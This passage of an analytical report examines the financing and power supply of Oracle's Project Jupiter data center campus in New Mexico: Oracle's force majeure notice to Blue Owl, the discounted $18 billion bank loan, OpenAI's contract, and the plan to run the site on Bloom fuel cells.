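Suppose the campus opens a year late and Blue Owl's reported returns correspond directly to part of the rent. Blue Owl earns $270 million a year on its $3 billion at 9 percent, and $330 million at 11 percent.

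- Without force majeure, Oracle would start paying the $330 million on the planned date. It would spend the first year of its term on buildings it couldn't use.
- With force majeure, Oracle would pay $270 million during the late year and then get its full term in working buildings.

Oracle would save $60 million in the late year, or $5 million a month. Over the whole lease it would pay Blue Owl $270 million more, because the year at the lower rent is added to the full term. Oracle mainly gains the use of the buildings for all the years it pays full rent.

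The debt is a bigger expense, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the notice would relieve Oracle of it. If the project has drawn the full $18 billion, each percentage point of interest costs $180 million a year. The notice could still be worth much more than $60 million a year if the higher rent also includes repayments of principal, because those would start later too. Reuters does not report whether the rent includes them.

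The Financial Times, as ServerNews relays it, gives a stricter version, in which Oracle owes rent for a delay of up to three years, whatever the cause. This may be another description of the construction-stage rent, which would continue through the delay. Or the lease may deny Oracle any relief during those three years, in which case the notice would achieve little. ServerNews also reports that lawyers were unsure whether force majeure could apply at all.

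Courts in the United States generally read force majeure clauses narrowly, and many contracts exclude the duty to pay money from them. Oracle also has to explain why the delay was outside its control when power was its own responsibility. Its June announcement makes this harder. *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026) describes the switch from gas turbines to fuel cells as a decision by Oracle and Yucca Growth Infrastructure, the power plant company. The switch meant withdrawing the earlier permit applications and starting again, so Blue Owl could argue that Oracle caused part of the delay.

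Oracle can reasonably answer that it cannot make a state agency issue a permit or a pipeline company finish on time, and that the turbine plan also faced opposition. A clause that lists delays in government permits as a cause would help Oracle much more than one that refers only to events like war and natural disasters.

The argument about gas weakened on October 8, when Bloomberg reported that Oracle might have gas trucked to the campus until the pipeline was ready, as it already did at a site outside Salt Lake City. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), a blog post that relays the report, puts the price at about four times that of pipeline gas. Courts rarely excuse a duty because it has become more expensive, so if trucked gas is workable, it would be harder to blame the late pipeline. Trucks would not solve the permit problem, which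 may be the stronger basis for the claim.

The outcome of such a dispute would depend on contract terms the public doesn't know, including which events the clause covers, whether it applies to rent or only to construction dates, and what happens after three years of delay. As of early December 2026, there were no news reports that Blue Owl had accepted or rejected the notice, or that either company had gone to court.

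### When the lease reaches Oracle's balance sheet

Unlike a bank loan, Oracle's promise to pay does not yet appear as a debt on its balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease on its balance sheet when the landlord makes the property available for use, which can be years after signing. On that date, the tenant records the present value of the future rent as a liability and the right to use the property as an asset of similar size.

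Before that date, the company describes significant commitments in the notes to its accounts. If it pays rent early, as Oracle appears to be doing, it generally records the payments as a prepayment. But a tenant that controls the building during construction must treat it as its own property from the start. Whether Oracle has that much control at Santa Teresa depends on the private contract.

An investor who looked only at Oracle's balance sheet could therefore miss a commitment that may run to tens of billions of dollars. The capital spending that Wheatley reports doesn't include it either, because future rent is not capital spending. This is ordinary accounting for any company renting unfinished buildings, but the omission matters more when the tenant cannot cancel, because the commitment is almost as firm as a loan.

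If the landlord hands over the finished buildings before Oracle has arranged electricity, they may still count as available. Oracle would then record the full liability before it could earn anything from OpenAI at the site.

### The claim of $325 million a month

On July 27, two months before the notice became public, a lawyer for the power plant company Yucca Growth Infrastructure told a state hearing officer that delay would cost Yucca $325 million a month, beginning in November. Bowling (2026) reported the exchange in *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center’s air quality permit application rescheduled*. The lawyer, Jennifer Bradfute, wanted an earlier public hearing on the air permit so that staff at the New Mexico Environment Department (NMED) could decide by their November 23 deadline. The hearing officer, Max Shepherd, refused at the meeting, but two days later a written order moved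 the hearing from October to September 14.

Bradfute was arguing for a faster schedule and was not under oath, and Bowling's report doesn't break down the figure. The $325 million a month, or $3.9 billion a year, is hard to match to any publicly known cost. Interest on the construction loan would reach that level only at a rate above 21 percent. Oracle's full rent, on the rough estimate above, would be a little over half of the $3.9 billion.

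Lost sales of electricity don't explain it well either. If the plant ran around the clock at its planned 2.45 gigawatts, Yucca would have to charge about 18 cents per kilowatt-hour to take in $325 million a month. The first computers were also not due until 2027, so Yucca would have had few customers for the power in November 2026.

The $325 million a month could include payments for fuel cells and other equipment already on order, idle construction crews, or penalties that Yucca would owe for late power. The power plant's budget in the county's bond papers is $15 billion, so monthly bills of this size are possible. But equipment payments that Yucca would have to make anyway count as losses from the permit delay only if the delay makes the equipment more expensive or leaves it unused. Without a breakdown, the figure is better treated as the developers' estimate of the money at stake than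 as a measured loss.

Yucca would bear the loss first, since Bradfute was speaking of her client, but some or all of it could pass to Oracle. Reuters' source said that power is Oracle's responsibility under the lease, and *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* (Pitcock, 2026) repeated Oracle's promise to pay all energy costs at the campus. But that promise was meant to reassure residents about their electricity bills, and it may not cover the cost of an idle plant. Who pays would depend on the contract between Oracle and Yucca, which is also private. Blue Owl looks better protected, because Oracle owes it rent either way. The county would not owe any of the money.

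Bradfute also warned that New Mexico could lose the project, telling Shepherd, "I'm not blowing smoke as I state that." The lease terms make it hard to believe that a delay of a few months would drive the project away. Oracle cannot cancel the lease, and Blue Owl and the banks have committed billions of dollars to buildings that can't be moved. By that week the project had employed nearly 2,800 construction workers, according to Oracle and STACK. The companies could slow the work or cut jobs, but leaving would cost them far more than waiting.

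The developers' later conduct also weakens the claim. The hearing did not go ahead in September, and in early November they joined the state in asking for a further delay. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported that this was the first delay they had sought and that the finished buildings still had no power. They may have concluded that a rushed hearing could end in a refusal or a successful appeal, either of which would cost more than a postponement. Even so, they asked for more time in the same month that, by their lawyer's account, delay would start to cost $325 million a month.

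## Who is lending the money to build the campus?

About 20 banks agreed in November 2025 to lend roughly $18 billion to build Project Jupiter. They planned to sell much of the debt to other investors, but the sale stalled, and by late 2026 one bank had sold its share at about 85 cents on the dollar. The banks depend on Oracle's rent for repayment, although Oracle is not the borrower, and Oracle depends on OpenAI to pay for the computing.

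### How the loan works

Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corp, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG (Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group) lead the loan. They are its administrative agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025), so they collect payments and deal with the borrower for the whole group. If 20 banks split the $18 billion equally, each would lend $900 million, though lead banks usually take more.

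The loans for the campus are project finance, which means the lenders rely on a single project for repayment. The borrower usually draws the money in stages as construction bills arrive and gives the lenders a claim on the buildings and the rent. If the project fails, the lenders can't normally make its owners pay more than they agreed to put in.

Blue Owl would lose its $3 billion before the banks lost any money, so selling the campus for about 14 percent less than it cost would still repay the banks in full. The bank loan probably doesn't pay for Oracle's computers or the power plant, because the loan and Blue Owl's money together match the real estate budget.

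In syndication, the lead banks sell parts of a large loan to other banks and investors. The lead banks first promise the whole sum so the builder can start work. They then earn fees for arranging the loan and sell most of it, which frees them to lend again. At Project Jupiter, the four lead banks had brought in the other banks by November 7, 2025, and were about to sell the debt more widely. The danger for the lead banks is that buyers lose interest before the sale is finished.

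### What a year's interest costs

Reports at the time put the interest rate under discussion at 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, and the term at four years with two possible one-year extensions. SOFR, the secured overnight financing rate, is what banks and funds pay to borrow cash overnight against US government debt. It changes daily and roughly follows the Federal Reserve's policy rate.

Assuming SOFR is 4 percent, the loan would carry 6.5 percent annual interest. On the full $18 billion, that is $1.17 billion a year, or nearly $100 million a month. The annual interest would be $1.08 billion with SOFR at 3.5 percent and $1.26 billion with SOFR at 4.5 percent. The actual bill is lower while part of the loan remains undrawn. Project finance borrowers also often swap a floating rate for a fixed one, but whether this borrower did so isn't public.

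Oracle's lease reportedly requires it to cover these costs during construction, so the banks should already be receiving interest. But the $18 billion principal falls due long before 18 years of rent could repay it.

### What the debt has sold for

The loan's price had fallen before Oracle's force majeure notice became public. On September 18, 2026, the Financial Times reported that banks in the group, including Santander and Jefferies, were quoting the loan at 89 to 91 cents per dollar of face value, while a sound loan normally trades close to 100. A Chinese summary of the report, 金融界's *硅谷巨头被曝180亿贷款危机，AI泡沫要破了？* (2026), says the wider sale had stalled and left banks holding more Oracle-related debt than they had planned.

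That summary attributes the stall to Oracle's growing debts and weakening credit. Another Chinese account, 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*, stresses local opposition in its headline. Both factors probably mattered. Oracle told investors on September 10 that the New Mexico campus was "definitely on track", according to *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026). Eight days later, lenders were already asking for a discount.

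HSBC also held early talks that month about insuring more than $1 billion of loans for data centers and other AI infrastructure, according to now財經's *AI融資丨滙控傳通過SRT交易對沖數據中心貸款風險*. In such a deal, known as a significant risk transfer, the bank keeps the loans and pays outside investors to absorb the first losses. Those investors often earn returns above 10 percent.

On November 5, Bloomberg reported that a seller, which it later identified as the Dutch bank ING, was auctioning about a dozen data center loans worth $500 million. Only $25 million of that was Project Jupiter debt. Banks usually sell such loans quietly and one at a time, so a public list of a dozen was unusual. Oracle's shares fell almost 7 percent that day, but the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, so the auction probably didn't cause most of the drop.

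The Financial Times then reported that Project Jupiter's loan would probably sell for about 85 cents on the dollar. 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026), which relays the report, adds that loans for Oracle's campuses in Texas and Wisconsin were still quoted above 90 cents. An HSBC sale supports the estimate for Project Jupiter. According to Alves (2026), in *Bancos começam a vender créditos ligados a centros de dados de IA*, the bank sold $300 million of the project's debt at about 85 percent of face value. It therefore lost about $45 million, less any fees it had earned on the loan.

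All three loans rely on Oracle as the tenant, so worries about Oracle or about AI spending in general should lower all three prices. Project Jupiter's discount is at least five cents larger than the others, and that gap roughly reflects problems specific to New Mexico, above all the missing power permit. Those problems would then account for at least a third of the 15-cent discount. This split is only rough because the loans trade rarely and the prices come from a few quotes and one sale.

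At a discount of 15 cents, buyers are also asking for much higher returns than the original lenders accepted. If SOFR stays at 4 percent and the loan has the reported terms, someone who bought at 85 cents in December 2026 would earn about 13 percent a year if the borrower repaid in November 2029. If the borrower used both extensions, the return would be about 10.5 percent, compared with the 6.5 percent the banks had agreed to.

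Banks also had ordinary reasons to sell. People familiar with the sales told the Financial Times that banks were mainly managing their portfolios, not trying to get rid of bad loans. Sales had been going on for months, and banks hurried to finish before the end of the year after Democratic gains in the midterm elections made stricter data center rules more likely. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank had also begun to examine how much banks had lent to data centers. These reasons don't explain why a bank would accept 85 cents on the dollar for loans to one Oracle campus when loans to others were quoted above 90.

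### OpenAI's contract with Oracle

Oracle expects to pay its rent out of what OpenAI pays for computing. Their July 2025 agreement covers up to 4.5 gigawatts and is worth more than $300 billion over five years, or about $60 billion a year on average. The companies have not published the contract, but news reports in September 2026 still used the $300 billion figure. The Chinese news outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) probably overstated Project Jupiter's role when it called the campus the core of the deal, since Oracle is building for OpenAI in several states.

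OpenAI's contract with Oracle, spread evenly over 4.5 gigawatts, is worth about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. If the Santa Teresa campus supplied one gigawatt, OpenAI would pay Oracle roughly six times the estimated full rent of $2.1 billion a year. But Oracle also has to pay for electricity and for the computers, which cost more than the buildings and whose cost it has to recover in fewer years.

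OpenAI cannot pay $60 billion a year from its present income. It expected revenue of $36 billion in 2026, rising to $350 billion in 2030, according to 金融界's *甲骨文180亿美元银团贷款分销停滞，贷款报价跌至面值九折* (2026). Even with that growth, it forecast spending $278 billion more than it took in over the five years. The article attributes the $278 billion to a July presentation seen by the Financial Times. A notice on the article says AI wrote it from other sources, so its figures may not be exact.

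OpenAI will not owe Oracle the average sum at once. Customers generally pay for cloud computing as they receive it, and none of the New Mexico buildings had power by late 2026, so the payments should grow as campuses open. To meet them, OpenAI needs its revenue to grow almost tenfold in four years and investors to supply more than $50 billion a year over that period. If investors stopped, OpenAI would struggle to pay Oracle what it promised, even under a firm contract.

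Oracle's lease also lasts much longer than OpenAI's agreement, at a reported 18 years compared with five. If both periods began in 2028, Oracle would owe rent for about 13 years after OpenAI's commitment ended. At the rough estimate of $2.1 billion a year, that is about $27 billion of rent with no customer yet under contract. OpenAI may well renew, or Oracle may find another customer, but by then Oracle would be selling access to old computers or paying for new ones.

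### The debt for Oracle's other Stargate sites

Other companies have borrowed on the strength of Oracle's leases at several Stargate campuses. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund to finance the world’s biggest* counted at least $72 billion of such debt across four states.

| Campus | Reported financing | Price or interest |
|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | About $18 billion, from banks | About 85 cents on the dollar in November 2026 |
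| Project Frontier, Texas, and Project Lighthouse, Wisconsin | About $38 billion, from banks | Quoted above 90 cents in November 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | $16.3 billion, mostly bonds | 7.5 percent a year |

The debt in the table is closer to $70 billion than $72 billion, because the Michigan total includes about $2 billion of the owners' money. The table leaves out Abilene, where Blue Owl raised roughly $10 billion on Oracle's lease. With Abilene, the total is about $80 billion, and Project Jupiter's share is a little under a quarter.

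Bonds for a similar campus in Michigan show the terms of long-term borrowing in the first half of 2026. The bonds last 19.5 years. The borrower pays only interest for the first six years, then repays the principal over about 13 years. PIMCO, a large bond investor, bought about $10 billion of the roughly $14 billion on offer. The Next Web reports that PIMCO bought so much because US banks had held back, and cites TD Cowen analysts who found that banks doubted demand for AI computing would last.

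The Next Web also argues that the bondholders are lending against the Michigan campus and not against Oracle's credit. This is legally true, since Oracle didn't issue the bonds, but the campus's income is Oracle's rent, so an Oracle default would hurt the bondholders too. The same is true in New Mexico. An investor who held debt from all the campuses would spread the construction risk but still depend on one tenant and, through it, largely on one customer.

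This concentration is a problem for the banks because they limit how much they will lend against any one company. A bank with debt from several of these campuses may reach its limit for Oracle even if it likes each project. In November, Société Générale was trying to sell about $300 million of the Texas and Wisconsin debt, according to 星島日報. If many banks are near their limits at once, the debt's price falls because there are too few buyers, even if no loan has gone bad.

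### Oracle's own finances

Oracle can still borrow, but it has less room to borrow than it had a year earlier. In July 2026, the rating agency S&P cut the company to BBB-, one step above junk. Before the cut, The Next Web reported that UBS analysts had said a fall to junk was unlikely.

Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in the quarter it reported in September, more than half of the roughly $50 billion it had expected to spend in its entire previous fiscal year. Its free cash flow, the cash from running the business minus capital spending, was minus $5.4 billion. The business therefore brought in about $23 billion in cash, enough to cover four fifths of the spending. Customers paying in advance can make a single quarter's cash flow higher than usual.

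Oracle's interest expense rose 55 percent to $1.4 billion in the quarter, Ehsan reports. At that rate, Oracle pays $5.6 billion a year in interest. The full rent at Project Jupiter would add fixed payments equal to more than a third of that amount. Oracle had not reported another quarter by early December 2026.

Meanwhile, Oracle raised another $20 billion on November 3 by selling shares and bonds. Santander, one of the banks that had quoted Project Jupiter's loan at a discount, helped sell a $10 billion bond issue, according to Economía Digital's *Santander vuelve a ayudar a Oracle a colocar 10.000 millones de deuda* (2026). If that issue was part of the same sale, shares made up about half of the $20 billion. Lenders generally welcome share sales because the company never has to repay the cash it raises.

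Oracle's management has also said that capital "does not all have to flow from Oracle's side", meaning that suppliers and partners will fund part of the expansion. Blue Owl and the banks provide such funding at Santa Teresa, but Oracle still bears much of the cost, because landlords who pay more to borrow will want more rent.

### Will the banks get their money back?

The banks have good reasons to expect payment over the next few years. Oracle owes rent whether or not the campus has power, and it has shown it can raise $20 billion in a single round. Blue Owl's $3 billion would absorb the first losses. Nobody involved has said the loan is impaired, and the only completed sale with a reported price was for less than 2 percent of it. A bank that holds its share of the loan and is repaid in full loses nothing from a low sale price in 2026.

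Oracle also argues that its growth rests on signed contracts, unlike the speculative building of earlier technology booms. It had $553 billion of contracted future revenue in early 2026. But OpenAI's $300 billion would be more than half of that, and OpenAI has never made an annual profit, so the contracts are weaker security than their total value suggests. The Next Web compares the situation with the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies that laid cables went bankrupt before the cables proved useful.

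The buildings are poor collateral without electricity. Their value could fall by far more than the 14 percent that Blue Owl's money covers. This risk should shrink considerably once the campus has power, which is one reason the loan's price could recover quickly if the state grants the air permit.

The lenders may face the most difficulty when the loan falls due. That is reportedly November 2029, less than a year after the whole campus is supposed to open, or November 2031 with both extensions. Rent can't repay the $18 billion by then. On an 18-year schedule at 7 percent interest, three years of payments would reduce the debt by less than a tenth. So the banks are counting on someone else to lend the project the money to repay the rest, probably through long-term bonds like those in Michigan.

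A delay would leave less time before that deadline. Alves notes that Oracle could spend longer paying the lower construction-stage rent, which would affect the income the banks had expected. If the campus opened a year late, at the end of 2029, the borrower would miss the first due date and need an extension, which lenders often grant with conditions. The borrower would then have to find new lenders with only a short record of full rent to show them.

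The new lenders would also take on more of the risk that OpenAI does not renew. A five-year contract that began in 2028 would have about two years left when the banks' loan fell due in 2031, but investors in 20-year bonds would be relying on Oracle to keep paying long after the contract ended. If S&P cut Oracle's rating by one more step, many bond funds could not buy the debt, because their rules limit them to investment-grade borrowers.

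Lenders should have plenty of money for data center debt, but there should also be plenty of borrowers. JPMorgan expects investment-grade lenders to provide more than $2.1 trillion to data centers over five years, according to 金融界. If the project refinanced at Michigan's 7.5 percent, interest on the full loan would cost $1.35 billion a year, $180 million more than in the example above. Oracle could probably afford that. A default in the next two years therefore looks unlikely, and the larger risk is that Oracle's credit or OpenAI's income will have worsened by the time the project has to refinance.

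## How would fuel cells power the campus?

Oracle plans to run Project Jupiter on up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells. Bloom Energy, a Californian manufacturer, would supply and operate them. The cells would turn natural gas into electricity next to the data centers, so the campus would rely very little on the public grid. Bloom has sold similar equipment for years, but never for an isolated site anywhere near this size.

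### Why the campus would make its own electricity

The main reason is speed. A utility usually has to build power plants and transmission lines before it can serve a very large customer, which can take many years. Bloom's chief executive, KR Sridhar, told investors in October 2026 that customers now value speed most in a power supply. He repeated an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a one-gigawatt data center loses $10 billion of revenue for every quarter of delay, according to 董's article *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元！* on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn.

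That estimate looks too high for Project Jupiter. OpenAI's contract is worth about $13 billion a year per gigawatt to Oracle, or a little over $3 billion a quarter. Nvidia and Bloom also both profit when customers hurry. But $3 billion is still far more than the roughly $150 million it costs to run a gigawatt for a quarter at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, so Oracle could pay double for power and come out ahead if it opened a few weeks sooner.

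The local utility, El Paso Electric, is also small compared with the campus. Its customers in El Paso and part of southern New Mexico together draw somewhat more than two gigawatts on the hottest summer days, about as much as Project Jupiter's plant could generate.

Oracle (2026) said in April that its promise to pay for the campus's energy would prevent any effect on local rates or the stability of the grid. When a utility builds for one big customer, it may recover part of the cost from its other customers, especially if the big one later leaves. A separate plant keeps the cost of new power stations off residents' bills, but it offers less protection against higher gas prices, because El Paso Electric burns gas too.

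Making its own power has not sped up the campus much so far. Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) described energy as a major hurdle for the project, largely because of permit delays and legal challenges. Bloom's equipment needs an air pollution permit at Santa Teresa, which the state had not granted by early December, although Sridhar told investors that the equipment is the quickest to approve because it needs no such permit.

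### From gas turbines to fuel cells

The first plan was for two gas-fired power plants, the East and West Microgrids, totaling 2,210 megawatts. Cleanview reports that the equipment in the permit applications matched two families of large General Electric turbines, the 7F and the 7HA. Each of these turbines produces a few hundred megawatts. Diesel generators would have provided backup.

When Oracle backed the turbine permits in early March 2026, Pitcock wrote that the company would later bring in "renewable, carbon-free energy, such as solar and/or fuel cells", in line with New Mexico's climate goals for 2045. Eight weeks later, the plan was for a power plant made up entirely of fuel cells running on natural gas, which is neither renewable nor carbon-free.

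The companies had probably begun changing their plans in March. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026), a draft explanation of the new permit, records that Oracle America withdrew its own air permit application on March 19. A consultant's pollution modeling for the fuel cells is dated April 27, the day the state received the new application from Yucca Growth Infrastructure and Oracle announced the change. The draft also names BorderPlex as Yucca's parent company, which is clearer evidence of their link than a shared address.

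Oracle announced that a single microgrid would replace both turbine plants and the diesel generators. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Amended Notice of Hearing* (2026) gives the microgrid's capacity as 2,462 megawatts.

Oracle cited local air quality and water as its reasons for the change. Julia Robin, Oracle's head of infrastructure planning, acknowledged that residents had asked how they could believe a company whose story had changed. Robin answered in *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* (2026) that the change showed Oracle was listening. Delivery times may also have mattered, since makers of large gas turbines had orders booked years ahead.

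### How a solid oxide fuel cell works

A solid oxide fuel cell is a thin ceramic plate with a coating on each side. Fuel flows past one coating, the anode, and air flows past the other, the cathode. The ceramic between them, the electrolyte, lets oxygen ions through but blocks electrons and gas. The cell works at 700 to 900 degrees Celsius because the ions move easily only through very hot ceramic.

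1. Filters take the sulfur out of the gas, since sulfur would damage the anode. The Santa Teresa plant would have about 95 filter units.
2. The gas meets steam at the anode. The heat and the anode's catalyst break the methane apart, a step known as reforming: CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂.
3. On the air side, oxygen picks up electrons and becomes oxygen ions: O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻.
4. The ions cross the ceramic and combine with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide, producing water and carbon dioxide. This releases the electrons.
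5. The electrons can't return through the ceramic, so they flow around an outside circuit to the air side. That flow is the electric current.
6. The cell reuses some of its heat and steam to reform more gas. The rest leaves with the carbon dioxide.

The overall reaction in a fuel cell is the same as in burning methane: CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O. A cubic foot of gas therefore yields about as much carbon dioxide in a fuel cell as in a turbine, so a fuel cell emits less only if it uses less gas to produce the same electricity. Fuel cells avoid the flame in which a turbine produces most of its nitrogen oxides.

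One cell produces very little power, so Bloom stacks hundreds into a power module. A cabinet called the Energy Server holds several modules and converts their direct current to the alternating current that buildings use. The plant at Santa Teresa would need more than 7,500 Energy Servers. Most would produce 325 kilowatts each, and a minority would produce 260. Groups of Energy Servers would share a total of 2,275 exhaust stacks.

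### Efficiency and wear

The New Mexico Environment Department's draft *New Source Review Permit* (2026) would allow the plant to use 136,782 million cubic feet of gas and generate 21.57 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. At a typical 1,030 British thermal units per cubic foot, that gas contains about 41.3 million megawatt-hours of energy, so the fuel cells would turn about 52 percent of it into electricity.

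Manufacturers often quote a higher efficiency for the same equipment because they leave out the energy that escapes in water vapor. Calculated that way, the efficiency would be about 58 percent.

A large gas turbine running alone converts roughly 35 to 40 percent of the energy in its gas to electricity, using the stricter measure. A new plant that also uses the turbine's exhaust to heat water for a steam turbine can reach about 55 percent. The fuel cells would use much less gas than turbines alone, but the best combined plants would be as efficient as the fuel cells or slightly more so. Fuel cells have an advantage at partial output, where turbines lose efficiency.

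Fuel cells also wear out faster than turbines. Over the years, heat alters the materials and the voltage drops, so an old cell needs more gas to make the same power. According to the state's draft, Bloom is expected to replace the power modules about every five years by hot swap, changing each module without shutting down the equipment around it.

At this size, Bloom would be replacing modules continuously. Replacing a fifth of the plant each year means replacing about 490 megawatts, or the modules for roughly four fuel cell servers every day. Over an 18-year lease, Bloom would replace the whole set about three times. Oracle's promise to pay for energy therefore covers these replacements as well as gas, unless its private contract with Bloom or Yucca divides the cost differently.

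Hunterbrook's *Do Bloom's Fuel Cells Work as Claimed?* concluded that the cells apparently do not perform as well as Bloom claims. It drew on state regulatory filings, generation data from abroad, and interviews with customers and former employees. Hunterbrook may profit if Bloom's shares fall, because an affiliated investment fund trades on its reporting. But generation data is better evidence than marketing material, and Bloom also has an interest in how its cells are judged.

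Inefficient fuel cells could reduce the Santa Teresa plant's annual output because the draft permit limits its gas use as well as its electricity generation. If the cells needed 10 percent more gas than expected, the plant could generate about 9 percent less electricity over a year before it reached the gas limit. Oracle could make up the difference only if the limit were higher than the plant's expected gas use.

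### Spare capacity and the October cap

The plant seems to have considerable spare capacity. In July, Robin wrote that the plant had "substantial redundancy" for the worst cases and that the campus didn't need all of the plant's power. The draft permit, from the same month, would have let every cell run at full output all year.

In October, Oracle proposed a limit on the plant's operating output that would cut its permitted emissions by about 35 percent. Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* states that the planned computing capacity would stay the same. If output falls by the same percentage as emissions, the plant would run at about 1.6 gigawatts, leaving more than 800 megawatts of cells in reserve. The original application apparently counted those reserve cells as if they would run all the time.

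The reserve has to be large because the fuel cells would also replace the diesel generators. Yucca told the state that it expected the data center to need no other backup, and the draft permit requires the cells to provide "all backup power". Neighboring units can easily cover the loss of one 325-kilowatt Energy Server, whereas a broken turbine could remove a few hundred megawatts.

But reserve cells wouldn't help if the gas stopped, because every cell depends on the same fuel. Oracle gave up diesel generators, which have their own tanks. That decision made the air around the site cleaner but removed a backup that doesn't depend on the pipeline. A long interruption in the gas supply would shut down the computers unless the campus had stored fuel or another source of power.

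### Sudden swings in demand

AI computers are hard for any power plant to supply because their demand changes so quickly. During training, thousands of chips work in step, and when they pause together to exchange results, a building's demand can drop and then jump back within seconds. Peter Gross, a data center specialist who advises Bloom, told AltEnergyMag (2024) that demand can easily go from 50 to 100 percent that quickly. He warned that a power source that can't keep up will "trip the entire site's power".

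On a public grid, one customer's swings in demand matter less because there are millions of other users, and the momentum of heavy spinning generators covers the first few seconds of a swing. An isolated fuel cell plant has neither advantage. Its electronics can draw more current from the cells almost at once, but the gas takes longer to arrive, and running short of fuel can permanently damage a cell.

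In 2024, Bloom introduced a new version of its fuel cell server to handle rapid changes in load. AltEnergyMag reports that, in a test described in a Bloom white paper, the server followed a rise in load from 40 to 100 percent almost instantly. This is encouraging, but Bloom ran the test itself, and making thousands of servers respond together without disturbing one another is harder.

Batteries can cover the gap, and they need to deliver a lot of power but don't need to hold much energy. Suppose the campus draws at most 1.6 gigawatts and its demand jumps from half of that to all of it. If the fuel cells took 30 seconds to catch up at a steady rate, the batteries would have to supply 800 megawatts at first, but only about 3.3 megawatt-hours in total. Batteries that could replace the whole plant for an hour would need to hold nearly 500 times as much.

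Under the county's bond papers, Yucca is responsible for installing batteries, but Oracle's announcements of the new design don't include their size. The draft permit allows only fuel cells to "generate and provide power" at the plant, which might exclude batteries if read literally. The state presumably meant to exclude engines and turbines, and batteries have no exhaust for an air permit to limit.

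Bloom's standard equipment is also designed to work with a grid. If utility power fails, an ordinary Energy Server goes into standby until it returns, or runs alongside a diesel generator, according to a brochure from Bloom Energy (2025). The servers normally match their output to the grid's voltage and frequency. Without a grid, some of the equipment on site has to set the voltage and frequency for the rest to match. Bloom supplies additional equipment to customers who want a microgrid, according to an earlier brochure from Bloom Energy (2024).

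### Starting without a grid

A cold fuel cell can't start itself. Other equipment has to heat it, run its air blowers and controls, and provide the first steam. The heating has to be gradual because the cell's ceramic can crack if its temperature changes quickly.

Oracle's solution is a small connection to the public grid. Robin describes a residential-scale substation that would supply the office building and power equipment startup and testing, and could provide limited backup in an emergency. The computers would normally run without grid power, so the same article's description of the plant as "completely disconnected from the grid" is accurate for their normal supply but not for the campus as a whole.

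The dispute with the county over a link to El Paso Electric could affect this connection. If the bond agreements prohibit even the small substation, Yucca would probably have to start the first servers from batteries, since the draft permit forbids even temporary generators that emit pollutants. Once some servers were running, they could supply the power to start the next ones.

Robin also hoped for a much larger connection that would let Oracle sell surplus power to New Mexicans. The October cap makes such sales less likely. If the state limits the plant to roughly what the computers need, the reserve cells could not run all year to supply other customers, even if the county allowed it.

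### Can Bloom build this much?

Project Jupiter's fuel cell plant would be about 30 times as large as anything Bloom has publicly disclosed. Hunterbrook identifies Bloom's largest sites as two 40-megawatt plants in South Korea, or 80 megawatts combined. By late 2025, Bloom had delivered a total of about 1.5 gigawatts across more than 1,200 sites, according to an estimate by the trade publication Data Center Frontier cited in I/O Fund's *Data Center*. The New Mexico plant alone would exceed that total by almost a gigawatt.

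The size is less of a concern than it would be for a new kind of turbine, because Bloom would only have to make and install thousands of copies of a machine it already sells. Installation can be quick. Sridhar told investors that Bloom had delivered power to an Oracle site in Utah in less than two months. But Bloom has not publicly shown that it can keep more than 7,500 servers working together as one isolated system.

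Bloom's factory capacity is a tighter limit. In spring 2026 the company could make about one gigawatt of fuel cells a year, and it planned to reach two by the end of the year. For the campus to open fully by the end of 2028, Bloom would have to deliver an average of about 1.2 gigawatts a year in 2027 and 2028. That is more than its entire output at the spring 2026 rate and about 60 percent of its output at the planned rate.

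Other customers also want Bloom's fuel cells. Oracle's agreement with Bloom covers up to 2.8 gigawatts for all its US data centers, and Project Jupiter could use nearly seven eighths of that. Only 1.2 gigawatts was under contract in April, and Microgrid Knowledge's *Project Jupiter Ditches Gas Turbines for Fuel Cell Microgrid to Power AI* (2026) reports that Bloom was deploying that capacity at Oracle sites across the country. Unless the companies had a separate contract, at least half of the New Mexico plant had no firm order when Oracle announced it.

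A still larger plan followed on December 1, 2026. Walton (2026) reported in *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* that SpaceX had applied for a Texas air permit for 4 gigawatts of Bloom cells. If SpaceX goes ahead, the project would take two years of Bloom's output at the planned rate. Replacement modules will also compete for factory capacity. Once Project Jupiter is fully running, its replacements alone would take about a quarter of the output of a factory that makes two gigawatts a year.

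董 reports that Bloom's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.24 billion, up 138 percent in a year, and that the company was already spending four times as much on plant and equipment as in all of 2025. Bloom also warned that expansion costs would hold down its profit margins in 2027. This growth makes it plausible that Bloom can supply the campus by 2028, but a late factory or a delay in one large order could still push back the last buildings. In the short term, the permit is the bigger obstacle.

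### House Bill 93 and the renewable energy pledges

New Mexico's Energy Transition Act requires large private utilities to get half of the electricity they sell from renewable sources by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040. Their supply must be carbon-free by 2045. A plant that runs entirely on gas could not meet those standards.

Project Jupiter doesn't have to meet the state's renewable energy requirements yet because of House Bill 93, which became law on April 8, 2025. The required renewable share applies to retail sales. Cleanview explains that a late-session amendment classed power from microgrids as "non-retail" until 2035, which exempts a campus that supplies its own power. Several lawmakers have called this a loophole.

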